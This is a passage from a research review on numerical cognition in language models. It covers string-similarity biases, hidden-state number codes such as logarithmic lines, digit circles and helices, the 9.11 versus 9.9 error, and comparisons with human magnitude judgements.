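Ratio and edit distance together explained 73 percent of the variance in the ratings, averaged over the six models. Ratio alone explained 61 percent and edit distance alone 21 percent. The two overlap because numbers that are close in value often share digits, so edit distance added about 12 points to what ratio explained. When Marjieh and colleagues replaced ratio with the plain difference between the numbers, the combined figure fell to 57 percent. This is better evidence of a human-like sensitivity to ratio than the small-model results, because it rests on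 individual pairs rather than a few averages.

Edit distance takes only four values for numbers below 1,000 (0, 1, 2 and 3), so it can't closely match a graded rating. The 21 percent may therefore understate how much spelling matters.

Some of the mixture could come from the wording of the question, since "similar" can refer to the quantity or to the written form. The researchers therefore wrapped the numbers in int() or str(), which mark a value in code as a whole number or as text. They also had three of the models rate the same numbers written in base 4 and base 8. The table shows the share of variance that each measure explained alone.

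| Ratings | Ratio | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, type not specified | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Six models, marked as whole numbers | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Six models, marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base 10 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base 4 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, base 10 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, base 4 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Marking the numbers as strings gave edit distance more influence, and marking them as whole numbers gave ratio more influence, but both still mattered under either label. Even with the string label, ratio explained more of the similarity judgments than edit distance did. Asking GPT-4o how "close" the numbers were, instead of how similar, had much the same effect as marking them as whole numbers, though edit distance still mattered slightly.

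In base 4, where 785 becomes 30101, edit distance became a stronger predictor than ratio for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Edit distance also contributed significantly in base 8. One explanation is that models rely more on the characters when they cannot easily work out a number's value, as people might with an unfamiliar notation. But numbers below 1,000 have up to five digits in base 4, so edit distance has more possible values and can explain more variance for that reason alone.

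It is not obvious why spelling would influence these models, because most of them probably do not receive the digits separately. Marjieh and colleagues write that they chose the range 0 to 999 because all six models read each of these numbers as a single token. This may not hold for Mixtral, since Baeumel and colleagues list Mistral's models among those that split numbers into digits. It does hold for Llama 3.1, and probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B still found information about both numerical size and spelling. The output of a probe trained to read the ratio-based distance correlated strongly with that distance (0.92), but it also correlated more with edit distance (0.39) than the two measures correlate with each other (0.27).

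### When spelling leads to the wrong choice

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the way a number is written could affect a practical decision. In one example, the task calls for a compound at about 785 parts per million, and the model must choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791, has the more similar concentration. 791 is closer in value, with a difference of 6 rather than 100, but 685 is closer as a string because it differs from 785 in one digit rather than two.

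Over thousands of such cases, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 36.9 percent of the time with three-digit numbers and 47.0 percent with five-digit numbers. The rates were 11.4 and 19.0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.02 and 0.41 percent for GPT-4o. The other three models' error rates fell between those of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

Some of the errors may have little to do with spelling. Guessing would give a 50 percent error rate, so the small Llama may have been close to guessing on five-digit numbers. The rules for generating cases also allow the two tubes to be almost equally far from the target, such as a target of 799 with tubes at 699 and 711. Cases in which the wrong tube shared no digits with the target would have separated string bias from general difficulty, but the experiment did not include any.

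### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models is a study of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that search engines can find texts with similar meanings. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of them, several released that year. They drew 50 whole numbers and 50 decimals at random between −1,000 and 1,000, then checked whether the models' similarity scores ranked pairs of numbers more like edit distance or the difference in value.

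In 19 of the 24 models, similarity between numbers matched their spelling better than their value. For pairs of whole numbers, edit distance between the characters was a better match than numerical difference in all 24. Google's EmbeddingGemma was an extreme case, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for edit distance and 0.03 for value over all pairs. Larger and newer models did no better as a group. In a separate test with units, the two models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely both rated 2.5 meters as more similar to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters.

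Cosine similarity gives every dimension of a vector the same weight, so it might hide numerical information the vector contains. Opitz and Michail therefore trained a weighted version to predict the true distances between measurements. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.33 to 0.36.

These results probably exaggerate the role of spelling, because Opitz and Michail measured value by plain difference, which also fitted worse than ratio in the work by Marjieh and colleagues. Sensitivity to spelling is also useful in embedding models, since people search for dates, version numbers and product codes. Opitz and Michail suspect that the training objective causes this sensitivity. Their findings are therefore weak evidence about how the chat models of 2026 would rate numbers. Marjieh and colleagues left models that reason before answering for future work.

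Written form also affects the hidden states of ordinary language models. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* examined six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and found that similarity dropped more sharply between one-digit and two-digit numbers than logarithmic distance predicts. Accounting for whether a pair crossed from 9 to 10 explained a further 5 to 27 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The drop was larger between 99 and 100, but absent at 15 and only slight at 150. Edit distance increases at the same boundaries, since going from 8 to 9 takes one edit, from 9 to 10 two, and from 99 to 100 three. Llama 3 showed the drop at 10 although it reads both 9 and 10 as single tokens.

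### Whether people do the same

Digits also influence how people compare numbers, as the unit–decade compatibility effect shows. In *Left digit bias in children’s and adults’ paper-and-pencil number line estimation*, adults who marked numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000 placed 798 and 802 further apart than their values warrant. *Number line estimation and standardized test performance* describes the same bias in prices. People judge $5.00 as significantly more expensive than $4.99, but do not judge $4.20 as more expensive than $4.19.

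The human bias, however, gives most weight to the leftmost digit, while edit distance counts every digit equally. In the test-tube problem, edit distance favors 685, but someone with a strong left-digit bias would see 685 as even further from 785 than it is and would correctly choose 791. The correct tube shares its first digit with the target in every case that Marjieh and colleagues constructed, so even a person who looked only at the first digit would make no errors. People and models are thus both sensitive to digits, but the left-digit effect would not produce the errors that the smaller Llama models make.

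Marjieh and colleagues did not collect similarity ratings from people, so it is harder to say whether the models' ratings are unlike human ones. Someone asked how similar 100 and 200 are might well mention the shared zeros. Dale Cohen's experiment with the digit 5 suggested that people can also ignore a number's value when a task does not require it. In *Single-digit Arabic numbers do not automatically activate magnitude representations*, 20 adults and 15 children judged whether two digits were the same or different, and only the digits' visual similarity significantly predicted their response times.

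### From similarity to comparison

Similarity could at most determine how hard two numbers are to compare. Because 8 is as similar to 9 as 9 is to 8, a model needs other information to identify which is larger.

The similarity ratings that models give do not reliably predict difficulty either. Edit distance explained 36 percent of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11 percent in Llama-3.1-70B's, yet GPT-4o made almost no string-based errors with the test tubes, while Llama-3.1-70B was wrong in 11 percent of the three-digit cases. Shared digits apparently affect GPT-4o's answers when it is asked about similarity in general, but not when the question is clearly about amounts. Similarity between hidden states is also an unreliable predictor of difficulty. Cacioli found that Llama and Mistral arranged numbers alike but had different patterns of difficulty.

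Two other studies examined models while they were comparing numbers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tried to predict models' answers from simple cues. On a subset called boundary examples, differences in the numbers' values and in their units gave an R² of 0.75, while cues based on the first digit or the number of digits reached at most 0.19. The researchers did not test edit distance, but the result makes it less likely that surface form drives these comparisons. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a probe trained to identify the larger of two numbers generally did better than one that estimated each number's size separately, and much better in four of seven open models. Those four models seem to compute the result of the comparison as separate information, which measuring the similarity of the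 two numbers would not recover.

The jump at 10 is the best evidence in the other direction. In five of the six models in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, confidence was higher for pairs on opposite sides of the boundary than for pairs on the same side with equal logarithmic distance. Less similar pairs were easier, as Shah and colleagues' linking hypothesis predicts. But a model that had learned that a whole number with more digits is always larger would show the same advantage without using similarity.

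## Whether hidden states hold a logarithmic scale, a linear scale or separate digits

A single score for the similarity of two hidden states, each with thousands of values, cannot show what makes the two numbers alike. Several teams have therefore tried to read specific properties of a number, such as its size or last digit, from its hidden state. They have reported a compressed number line, a readable value, a circle for each digit, a set of waves and a helix, often in the same models.

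### Numbers along a line

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models prompts such as "14=14, 8=8, 1003=1003, 92=" and collected the hidden state at the last equals sign. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, and recorded each number's position along that direction. In five models the positions followed numerical order closely, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but in Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was only 0.41. The direction accounted for 31 to 60 percent of the variation in the hidden states, so much of the difference between numbers was along other directions.

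To measure the spacing, the researchers drew numbers from clusters around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They estimated β, the factor by which the gap between clusters grows from one power of ten to the next. β is 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale, and a value below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. Across the five ordered models, β ranged from 0.54 (Pythia-2.8B) to 1.33 (Llama-3.2-1B), all far closer to logarithmic than to linear spacing.

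However, the number of digits alone could produce this result. About half the numbers in each cluster lie on each side of a power of ten, so the average digit count rises by one from each cluster to the next. A model that stored only the digit count would have evenly spaced clusters and a β of 1. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters to check for effects of length. The strings showed almost no order in GPT-2 Large (0.11), but in Pythia-2.8B they were nearly as well ordered as the numbers (0.89 against 0.94) and about as compressed (0.53 against 0.54), so Pythia's number line may mostly reflect length.

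In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used probes that predicted the logarithm of each number. "Linearly" refers to the probe, which is a weighted sum, and not to an evenly spaced scale. If a weighted sum of the hidden states gives the logarithm, the hidden states contain a logarithmic scale, so this study agrees with AlQuabeh and colleagues more than its title implies.

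Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B on 9,000 addition problems, with 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. The probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, but at every layer, fewer than half were within 1 percent of the true number. With this mix of lengths, digit count alone explains about 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm, so a probe could achieve a strong correlation by detecting only length. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar estimates for all numbers with the same number of digits. By layer 10, its estimates followed the actual values closely, which digit count cannot explain.

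### Digits, waves and a helix

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first looked at models' arithmetic mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum was 833, it was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. An imprecise internal scale should produce mostly near misses, so Levy and Geva suspected that the model stores digits separately.

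Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit that maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, where the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91 percent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. The same method rarely exceeded 20 percent in other bases. The Llama result is more surprising because its tokens do not separate a number's digits.

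A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions found the exact value less than 1 percent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a probe could locate a number roughly and still almost always miss the exact value. The low score therefore does not show that size is missing from the hidden states.

Levy and Geva also had Llama 3 8B choose the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. Its error rate was 6 percent when the units differed, 3 percent when the tens differed and 8 percent when the hundreds differed. A model that compared numbers by their position on a scale of size should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ, because those pairs are at least 100 apart.

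Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B with a line and four circles. For a number *a*, their description consists of *a* itself and the pair

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

for each period *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair traces a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. Combining a circle with a line gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives 17 as an example. It sits at position 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10 and at 17 on the circle of period 100. Goodfire suggests that models need the small circles because the large one is imprecise. On the large circle 16, 17 and 18 are almost at the same point, while the circle of period 2 puts 17 on the opposite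 side from both neighbours.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this structure by replacing the hidden state of one number in an addition problem with a version rebuilt from the helix. The full original state raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, the circles without the line by 6.83, and a smooth curve with no circles by only 3.09. For division by 5 with the remainder dropped, the smooth curve did as well as the helix (4.55 each). That task depends mainly on approximate size, as comparison does, so the circles may matter less for comparison than for addition, though Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test comparison.

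Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. They compared four probes on the numbers 0 to 999, each with a different target: the number itself, its logarithm, a pattern of waves or its binary digits. The wave probe recovered the exact number almost perfectly in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. They present this as contradicting Zhu and colleagues, but they counted only exact matches, so an estimate of 501 for 500 was marked wrong and a scale that gives approximate size would fail the test. OLMo 2 32B was an exception to the wave pattern, yet it made errors on only 0.05 percent of additions.

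*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, a follow-up by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), found that the number embeddings of eight models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. Wave probes also exceeded 80 percent accuracy on later hidden states at nearly every layer, and a probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. The team calls the pattern "almost perfectly universal", but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B.

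A periodic pattern in a model's number embeddings is also weaker evidence of separate digits than a successful probe. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. They found the same peaks in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older network design, on the same text. A probe for the last digit, scored from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), reached 85 on the transformer's embeddings and about 0 on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM had the larger peak at period 10. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other respects that the groups for the ten digits overlapped.

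### What each code does with 199 and 201

The numbers 199 and 201 are close in value but differ in every digit. The table shows the distance between them in each code, along with the distances for two other pairs. The angles give the separation around each circle.

| Code | 199 and 201 | 199 and 299 | 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced line | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Logarithmic line (natural logarithm) | 0.01 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
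| Digit circles: hundreds, tens, units | 36°, 36°, 72° | 36°, 0°, 0° | 0°, 0°, 72° |
| Waves of period 100, 10, 5, 2 | 7°, 72°, 144°, 0° | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 7°, 72°, 144°, 0° |

Larger numbers are further along both the logarithmic and the linear scale, so either makes the order easy to find. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between 1 and 3 is about 110 times the gap between 199 and 201. With a Weber fraction of 0.2, a model comparing positions on this scale would order 199 and 201 correctly only about 51 percent of the time. On a linear scale with the same noise everywhere, the two pairs would be equally hard to compare, so there would be a distance effect but no size effect.

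If a model represents each digit on a circle and gives the hundreds digit priority, comparing 199 with 201 is as easy as comparing 199 with 299. If it also gave some weight to the tens and units digits, 199 against 201 would be harder, because both of those digits are larger in 199. People show the same difficulty in the unit–decade compatibility effect. The circles also don't put the digits in order, because 9 is next to 0, so a model would need a further step to work out that 9 is larger.

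Waves are good for identifying a number exactly but poor for ordering numbers. Any two numbers that are 2 apart have the same separation on all four circles, so the circles separate 199 and 201 exactly as they separate 1 and 3. The circles return to the same positions every 100 steps, so telling 199 from 299 requires the line or slower waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, slow waves contribute the approximate magnitude of an answer, while fast ones contribute details such as whether it is odd or even.

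### Why the findings can coexist

A hidden state can hold all of these codes at once. One direction could encode size while the circles occupy others. PCA would find the direction along which hidden states vary most, while a trained probe would find the directions that best predict its target, even if they account for little of the variation.

AlQuabeh and colleagues' results depended heavily on the method. Besides PCA, they used partial least squares, which fits a direction to the numbers' true values. The rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.41 with PCA and 0.93 with partial least squares. For Mistral-7B, β rose from 1.05 to about 15, although the higher estimate had a wide margin of error. The best layers differed between the methods, but the same model could still look logarithmic with one and evenly spaced with the other.

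The range of numbers tested also matters, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. Halfway between 500 and 600, the curve is above the straight line joining its endpoints by about 2 percent of the total rise between them, compared with 35 percent halfway between 1 and 100. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that a study limited to a narrow range could therefore find even spacing in a model whose scale is logarithmic overall.

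Digit circles and waves may be the same code. The units circle is the wave of period 10. On a circle of period 100, each number is 3.6 degrees further round than the last, so the numbers with a tens digit of 7 fill an arc of about 32 degrees, and those with an 8 fill the next arc. A probe that rounds to the nearest of ten points could read every tens digit from this smooth wave.

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, but their test cannot distinguish the two codes either. They moved a number to the opposite point on one circle, which should turn 375 into 325 if the circle represents the tens digit. Reversing a wave of period 100 should do the same. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, and about half of its answers were close. Shifting the hidden state along a single value direction, as Zhu and colleagues did, succeeded less than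 1 percent of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably also uses other information.

This reconciliation can be tested using numbers that all have the same number of digits. If the hidden states contain a logarithmic scale, the compression should remain. Equal spacing between the numbers from 100 to 999 would suggest that the apparent compression comes from digit count. Cacioli found that logarithmic spacing fitted best at every layer tested, but those numbers ran from 1 to 1,000 and so differed in digit count.

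Kantamneni and Tegmark found that position along the main PCA direction in GPT-J changed almost linearly with the number from 0 to 99. A narrow range cannot explain this, because 1 to 10 would take up as much of a logarithmic scale as 10 to 100. Compression might develop in later layers, since they measured after the first, or GPT-J might differ from the models AlQuabeh and colleagues tested. Applying all the methods to the same model, layer, prompt and numbers would be a more direct test.

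### Jumps where numbers gain a digit

Hidden states change abruptly where numbers gain a digit, at 10 and 100, and no smooth scale explains these jumps. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbouring numbers. Adding a jump at 100 to the logarithmic scale improved the fit 4 to 13 times as much as adding one at 10. In most of the models, adding a fixed distance described the jump better than stretching the existing distances.

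Similar breaks appear in other studies that weren't designed to find them. When Kantamneni and Tegmark extended the range of numbers for GPT-J to 360, the main PCA direction showed a sharp break at 100. In Levy and Geva's plot of an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the numbers 0 to 99 form a separate half circle.

The jump seems to come from the written form of the number rather than from any concept of "small" and "large" numbers. Temperatures showed no comparable jump at the boundary between hot and cold, near 22°C, where the number of digits does not change. A version of Llama 3 without instruction training had nearly the same jump as the instruction-trained version. All six models had the jump, but only Gemma and Qwen reliably identified whether a number had one digit or two when asked.

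*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compares these jumps to the decade effects in human response times, but the boundaries differ, because the slowdown that Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler found between 49 and 50 involves no change in the number of digits. The closest test in the models is at 150, where the tens digit changes but the length does not, and the extra distance there was slight. This test is weak because its numbers ran from 130 to 170 and included other decade boundaries. A closer human parallel is the comparison of numbers with three to six digits, where response times depend heavily on whether the two numbers have the same length.

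The jump that occurs when numbers gain a digit is useful for comparing whole numbers, because the number with more digits is always larger. It separates 99 from 101 more clearly than a logarithmic scale would, but it doesn't help with 199 and 201, which both have three digits.

### How context changes the arrangement

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Zhimin Hu, Lanhao Niu and Sashank Varma placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparison, arithmetic and order. They found that the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. When they rotated, shifted and rescaled the arrangements to match, the remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers.

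The part of the hidden state that held the arrangement varied by task, however. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20 percent of the variation for another, though sentences about the next number and the previous number overlapped more, at 36 to 42 percent. The researchers also found that a linear transformation could turn most of the arrangements into one another, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. They give no shuffled baseline for these correlations, which can be high by chance with only a few dozen sentences per task.

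The direction that separates odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the direction of size (88.8 degrees). This supports the idea that one state can hold several codes without interference. An angle this close to 90 degrees does not require any special organisation, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular.

Probes may also fail on text unlike the text they were trained on. Štefánik and colleagues trained some probes on arithmetic prompts and others on ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes trained on sentences worked on both kinds of text, but those trained on arithmetic failed on sentences. A scale found when a model reads a list of bare numbers may therefore be hard to find in the same form when it reads a medical record.

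Models may also arrange recalled quantities differently from numbers given in the prompt. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for celebrities' birth years and looked for an ordered line in the hidden states at the question mark, before the model had written any number. The rank correlation was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B, although the researchers had kept only questions that the models answered correctly.

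### Information that a probe can read may go unused

Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct results of arithmetic problems from a model's hidden states. When the model got a division problem wrong, a probe on at least one layer still gave the correct result 94 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for multiplication. The model might hold the right answer and fail to use it, but a probe with access to both input numbers might be doing part of the calculation itself. Counting a success at any layer also raises the percentages.

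Steering results suggest that the model uses some of this information. When the team shifted hidden states towards the pattern their probes associated with the correct result, they fixed up to 42 percent of division errors and 30 percent of multiplication errors. These are best-case figures, because the team chose the strength of the shift that worked best for each layer and operation.

A code can be clearest in one layer but have more effect on the model's comparisons in another. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports that shifting Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hidden states at layer 5, along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, changed the model's confidence in its comparisons by 0.62. Shifting them at layer 16, where the jump between 9 and 10 was clearer, changed it by only 0.02.

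Zhu and colleagues found an even more direct mismatch between what a probe can recover and what a model uses. Mistral-7B reads numbers one digit at a time, and a probe at each digit can recover the value of the number so far, which is 56 at the 6 in 5678. The researchers gave the model 5678 + 1234 and replaced the hidden state at the 6 with the state at the second digit of 9999, where the value so far is 99. If the model used that value, its answer should have risen by 4,300. It rose by 300, as though only the 6 had become a 9. For this addition, the model used the digit rather than the value so far. It might still use that value to compare numbers, but Zhu and colleagues tested only arithmetic.

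## What models answer when asked which number is larger

A model's answers are the most direct evidence of which comparisons are hard for it, whatever its hidden states contain. But current models are almost always right about two plain numerals. To detect a distance effect, researchers have had to measure confidence or the length of written reasoning, or ask harder questions that use number words, scientific notation or units.

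### From GPT-3 to near-perfect scores

In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) measured GPT-3's confidence instead of response time. They defined confidence as the probability of the right answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When they asked about two numbers directly, GPT-3 was too certain for any differences to show, so they told it that x was one number and y another, and asked whether x was less (or greater) than y. They phrased the question in 120 ways for each pair of number words from "one" to "nine", varying the order, the comparison word and the layout.

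GPT-3 was generally more confident when the numbers were further apart, and the same was true for larger round numbers and for the sizes of animals, such as an ant and a whale. It was also more confident when the word "hundred" followed both numbers. Since 300 and 400 have the same ratio as 3 and 4, its confidence did not depend on ratio alone. The study's statistical tests overstate how certain the result is, because they treat 120 rewordings of a question to a single model as separate observations.

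Letters of the alphabet produced no distance effect, and months produced a reverse effect, with GPT-3 more confident about neighbouring months than distant ones. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the distance effect applies to size but not to order. Alternatively, the order of neighbouring months may be easier to recall because they often appear together in text.

Newer models also show both patterns. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested 22 models on rankings they had learned in training, such as cities by population. Accuracy was higher for items six places apart than for neighbours in 82 of 110 combinations of model and attribute. When the models had to learn a ranking from the prompt instead, 15 of the 22 did worse on items six places apart than on neighbours. Most also needed more written reasoning for those items, as they would if they worked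 through the ranking one step at a time.

Comparing plain numerals stopped being a useful test some time ago. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested were perfectly accurate at finding the largest or smallest number, sorting, and a task with intervals, and it describes these tasks as effectively solved. Multiplication and division remained hard for models that did not reason in writing first. Leading models have improved since then, and by late 2026 they make so few errors on ordinary comparisons that their error rates hardly differ between easy and hard pairs.

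### The 9.11 error

In 2024, leading chatbots drew attention by answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to how numbers are split into tokens. Models often process 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". According to the survey, they then compare the last tokens and answer that 9.11 is larger because 11 is larger than 9.

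Tokenization can't fully explain these errors. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints the reasoning that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 9.11 and 9.8. After matching the 9s, the model wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. It treated the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, even though Qwen2.5 reads each digit as a separate token and so never received 11 as a unit. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a reasoning model about a fifth as large compared 8.11 with 8.9 correctly after rewriting 8.9 as 8.90.

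Training text could easily teach models to rank 9.11 above 9.9, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and numbered document sections. The error may also depend on the question's format. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) treats it that way in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, comparing the same question with and without an opening "Q:". If such a small change affects the answer, the model can probably compare decimals correctly but does not always do so.

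A distance effect does not explain these errors. A noisy internal scale makes close numbers hard to tell apart, but at worst the model would guess and be right half the time. A model that consistently chooses 9.11 must be following some other rule. The whole-number rule would fail just as badly on 1.11 and 1.9, even though 1.9 is 71 percent larger.

### Length of written reasoning

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues, is the best-known study of reasoning length as a measure of difficulty. It found that reasoning length closely matched human response times, but on tasks other than number comparison.

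The tasks Hu and Wang list are arithmetic, two kinds of logic problem, relational reasoning, judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. Relational reasoning, in which the solver works out how two things rank from statements about other pairs, is the closest to number comparison. The study's correlation of 0.97 between tasks is weak evidence about pairs of digits, because it is based on a handful of task averages. MIT News reports that arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and ARC puzzles the most.

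The most detailed evidence comes from Hu and Wang's own tests of addition and subtraction. Carrying a digit significantly slowed people when the problems were in numerals, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B likewise wrote significantly more when problems in numerals required carrying, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B matched the human pattern less well. If carrying a digit affects a model's reasoning, the distance between two numbers might too.

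Number comparison would be a clean test of whether a model's token counts predict human response times, because 2 and 9 take as long to read as 8 and 9. Reading time complicates other tasks. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took longer on longer items (a correlation of 0.67). GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still predicted human response times after the researchers removed the effect of length.

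Other studies give reasons for doubt. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking, found that models used many more tokens on harder items, but it estimated difficulty statistically rather than from human response times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match with response times when people and models judged made-up words. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that people find hard to process, but often wrote roughly 1,000 tokens on ordinary sentences too.

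Familiarity is a more specific problem for number comparison. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a model's reasoning about mazes depended on how closely they resembled its training mazes, not on their complexity. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so a model that wrote less about familiar numbers would appear to have a size effect. Krajcsi and colleagues also attribute the human size effect for digits to small numbers being more common.

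The comparison may not happen in a model's written reasoning. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked Qwen3 models which of two entities had the larger value of some numeric attribute. In a manual check of their reasoning, the models often seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

The closest thing to a test on numbers is two sample outputs in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, by Mutsumi Sasaki and colleagues. In one, Qwen3-4B-Thinking converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm, then identified it as smaller than 46.431 mm. In the other, which compared 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, it also converted the units, but the output described 0.047 mm as tiny and the other length as "way larger". Two examples can't establish a distance effect. A proper test would count tokens over many pairs while keeping the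 size and familiarity of the numbers constant.

### A logarithmic scale without matching answers

Cacioli made the fullest attempt to connect a model's internal scale with its answers, testing Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B under a preregistered plan and adding Qwen-2.5-7B afterwards. In all three models, at every layer in the second half of the network, the distances between hidden states matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms more closely than the differences between the numbers themselves. At Llama's best layers, logarithmic distance explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation between pairs, while linear distance explained 14 to 32 percent. The logarithmic fit was weaker in Qwen, where it explained at most 54 percent of the variation at any layer before the last and somewhat more at the last.

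Digit count explained 8 to 15 percent of the variation in this pattern after accounting for the logarithm, while the logarithm explained 55 to 63 percent after accounting for digit count. Nouns about as common as the numbers had no comparable arrangement. Llama and Mistral also arranged durations and distances in a compressed way. Cacioli planned to test for repeating patterns, such as waves, only if the smooth curves fitted badly. The curves fitted well enough that Cacioli didn't run this test, so the results don't rule out waves in the same hidden states.

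In the geometry results, Cacioli also fitted a power law, in which the distance between two numbers *m* and *n* depends on |*m*^β − *n*^β|. The scale is linear when β is 1 and approaches a logarithm as β nears 0. The fitted β was about 0.01 in all three models. Cacioli reads this as stronger compression than in any human sense, but the value looks suspicious because different models agree so closely. The fitting procedure may have reached the lowest value it allowed. If so, 0.01 does not measure the true compression, which could be even stronger than logarithmic.

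Cacioli used expressions such as "three dozen" in place of numerals so that the models would make errors, and had them answer A or B. The numbers in each pair differed by a factor of 1.05 to 3. The table shows the results and the models' accuracy on plain numerals in the same answer format.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on expressions | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Better predictor of accuracy | Ratio | Difference | Ratio |
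| Weber fraction | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Range of uncertainty | 0.04 to 0.36 | not given | 0.04 to 1.53 |
| Correct on plain numerals | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |

The estimated Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen fall within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but Qwen's estimate is so imprecise that the true value could be almost anything. More seriously, Llama's accuracy does not follow the human curve. It rose only from 75 percent when the numbers differed by a factor of 1.05 to 89 percent when they differed by a factor of 3, whereas the standard formulas predict a rise from about 57 percent to over 99 percent for a Weber fraction of 0.20. Llama's accuracy at the smallest ratio alone implies a Weber fraction of about 0.05, and its accuracy at the largest implies about 0.63. These calculations use the raw scores, while Cacioli corrected for a preference for one answer position. That correction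 seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference.

Llama was therefore much better on close pairs than the human model predicts, and much worse on pairs that were far apart. Noise on an internal scale should cause almost no errors when one number is three times the other. Misreading an expression like "three dozen" could cause errors at any distance, so it would better explain the shallow curve.

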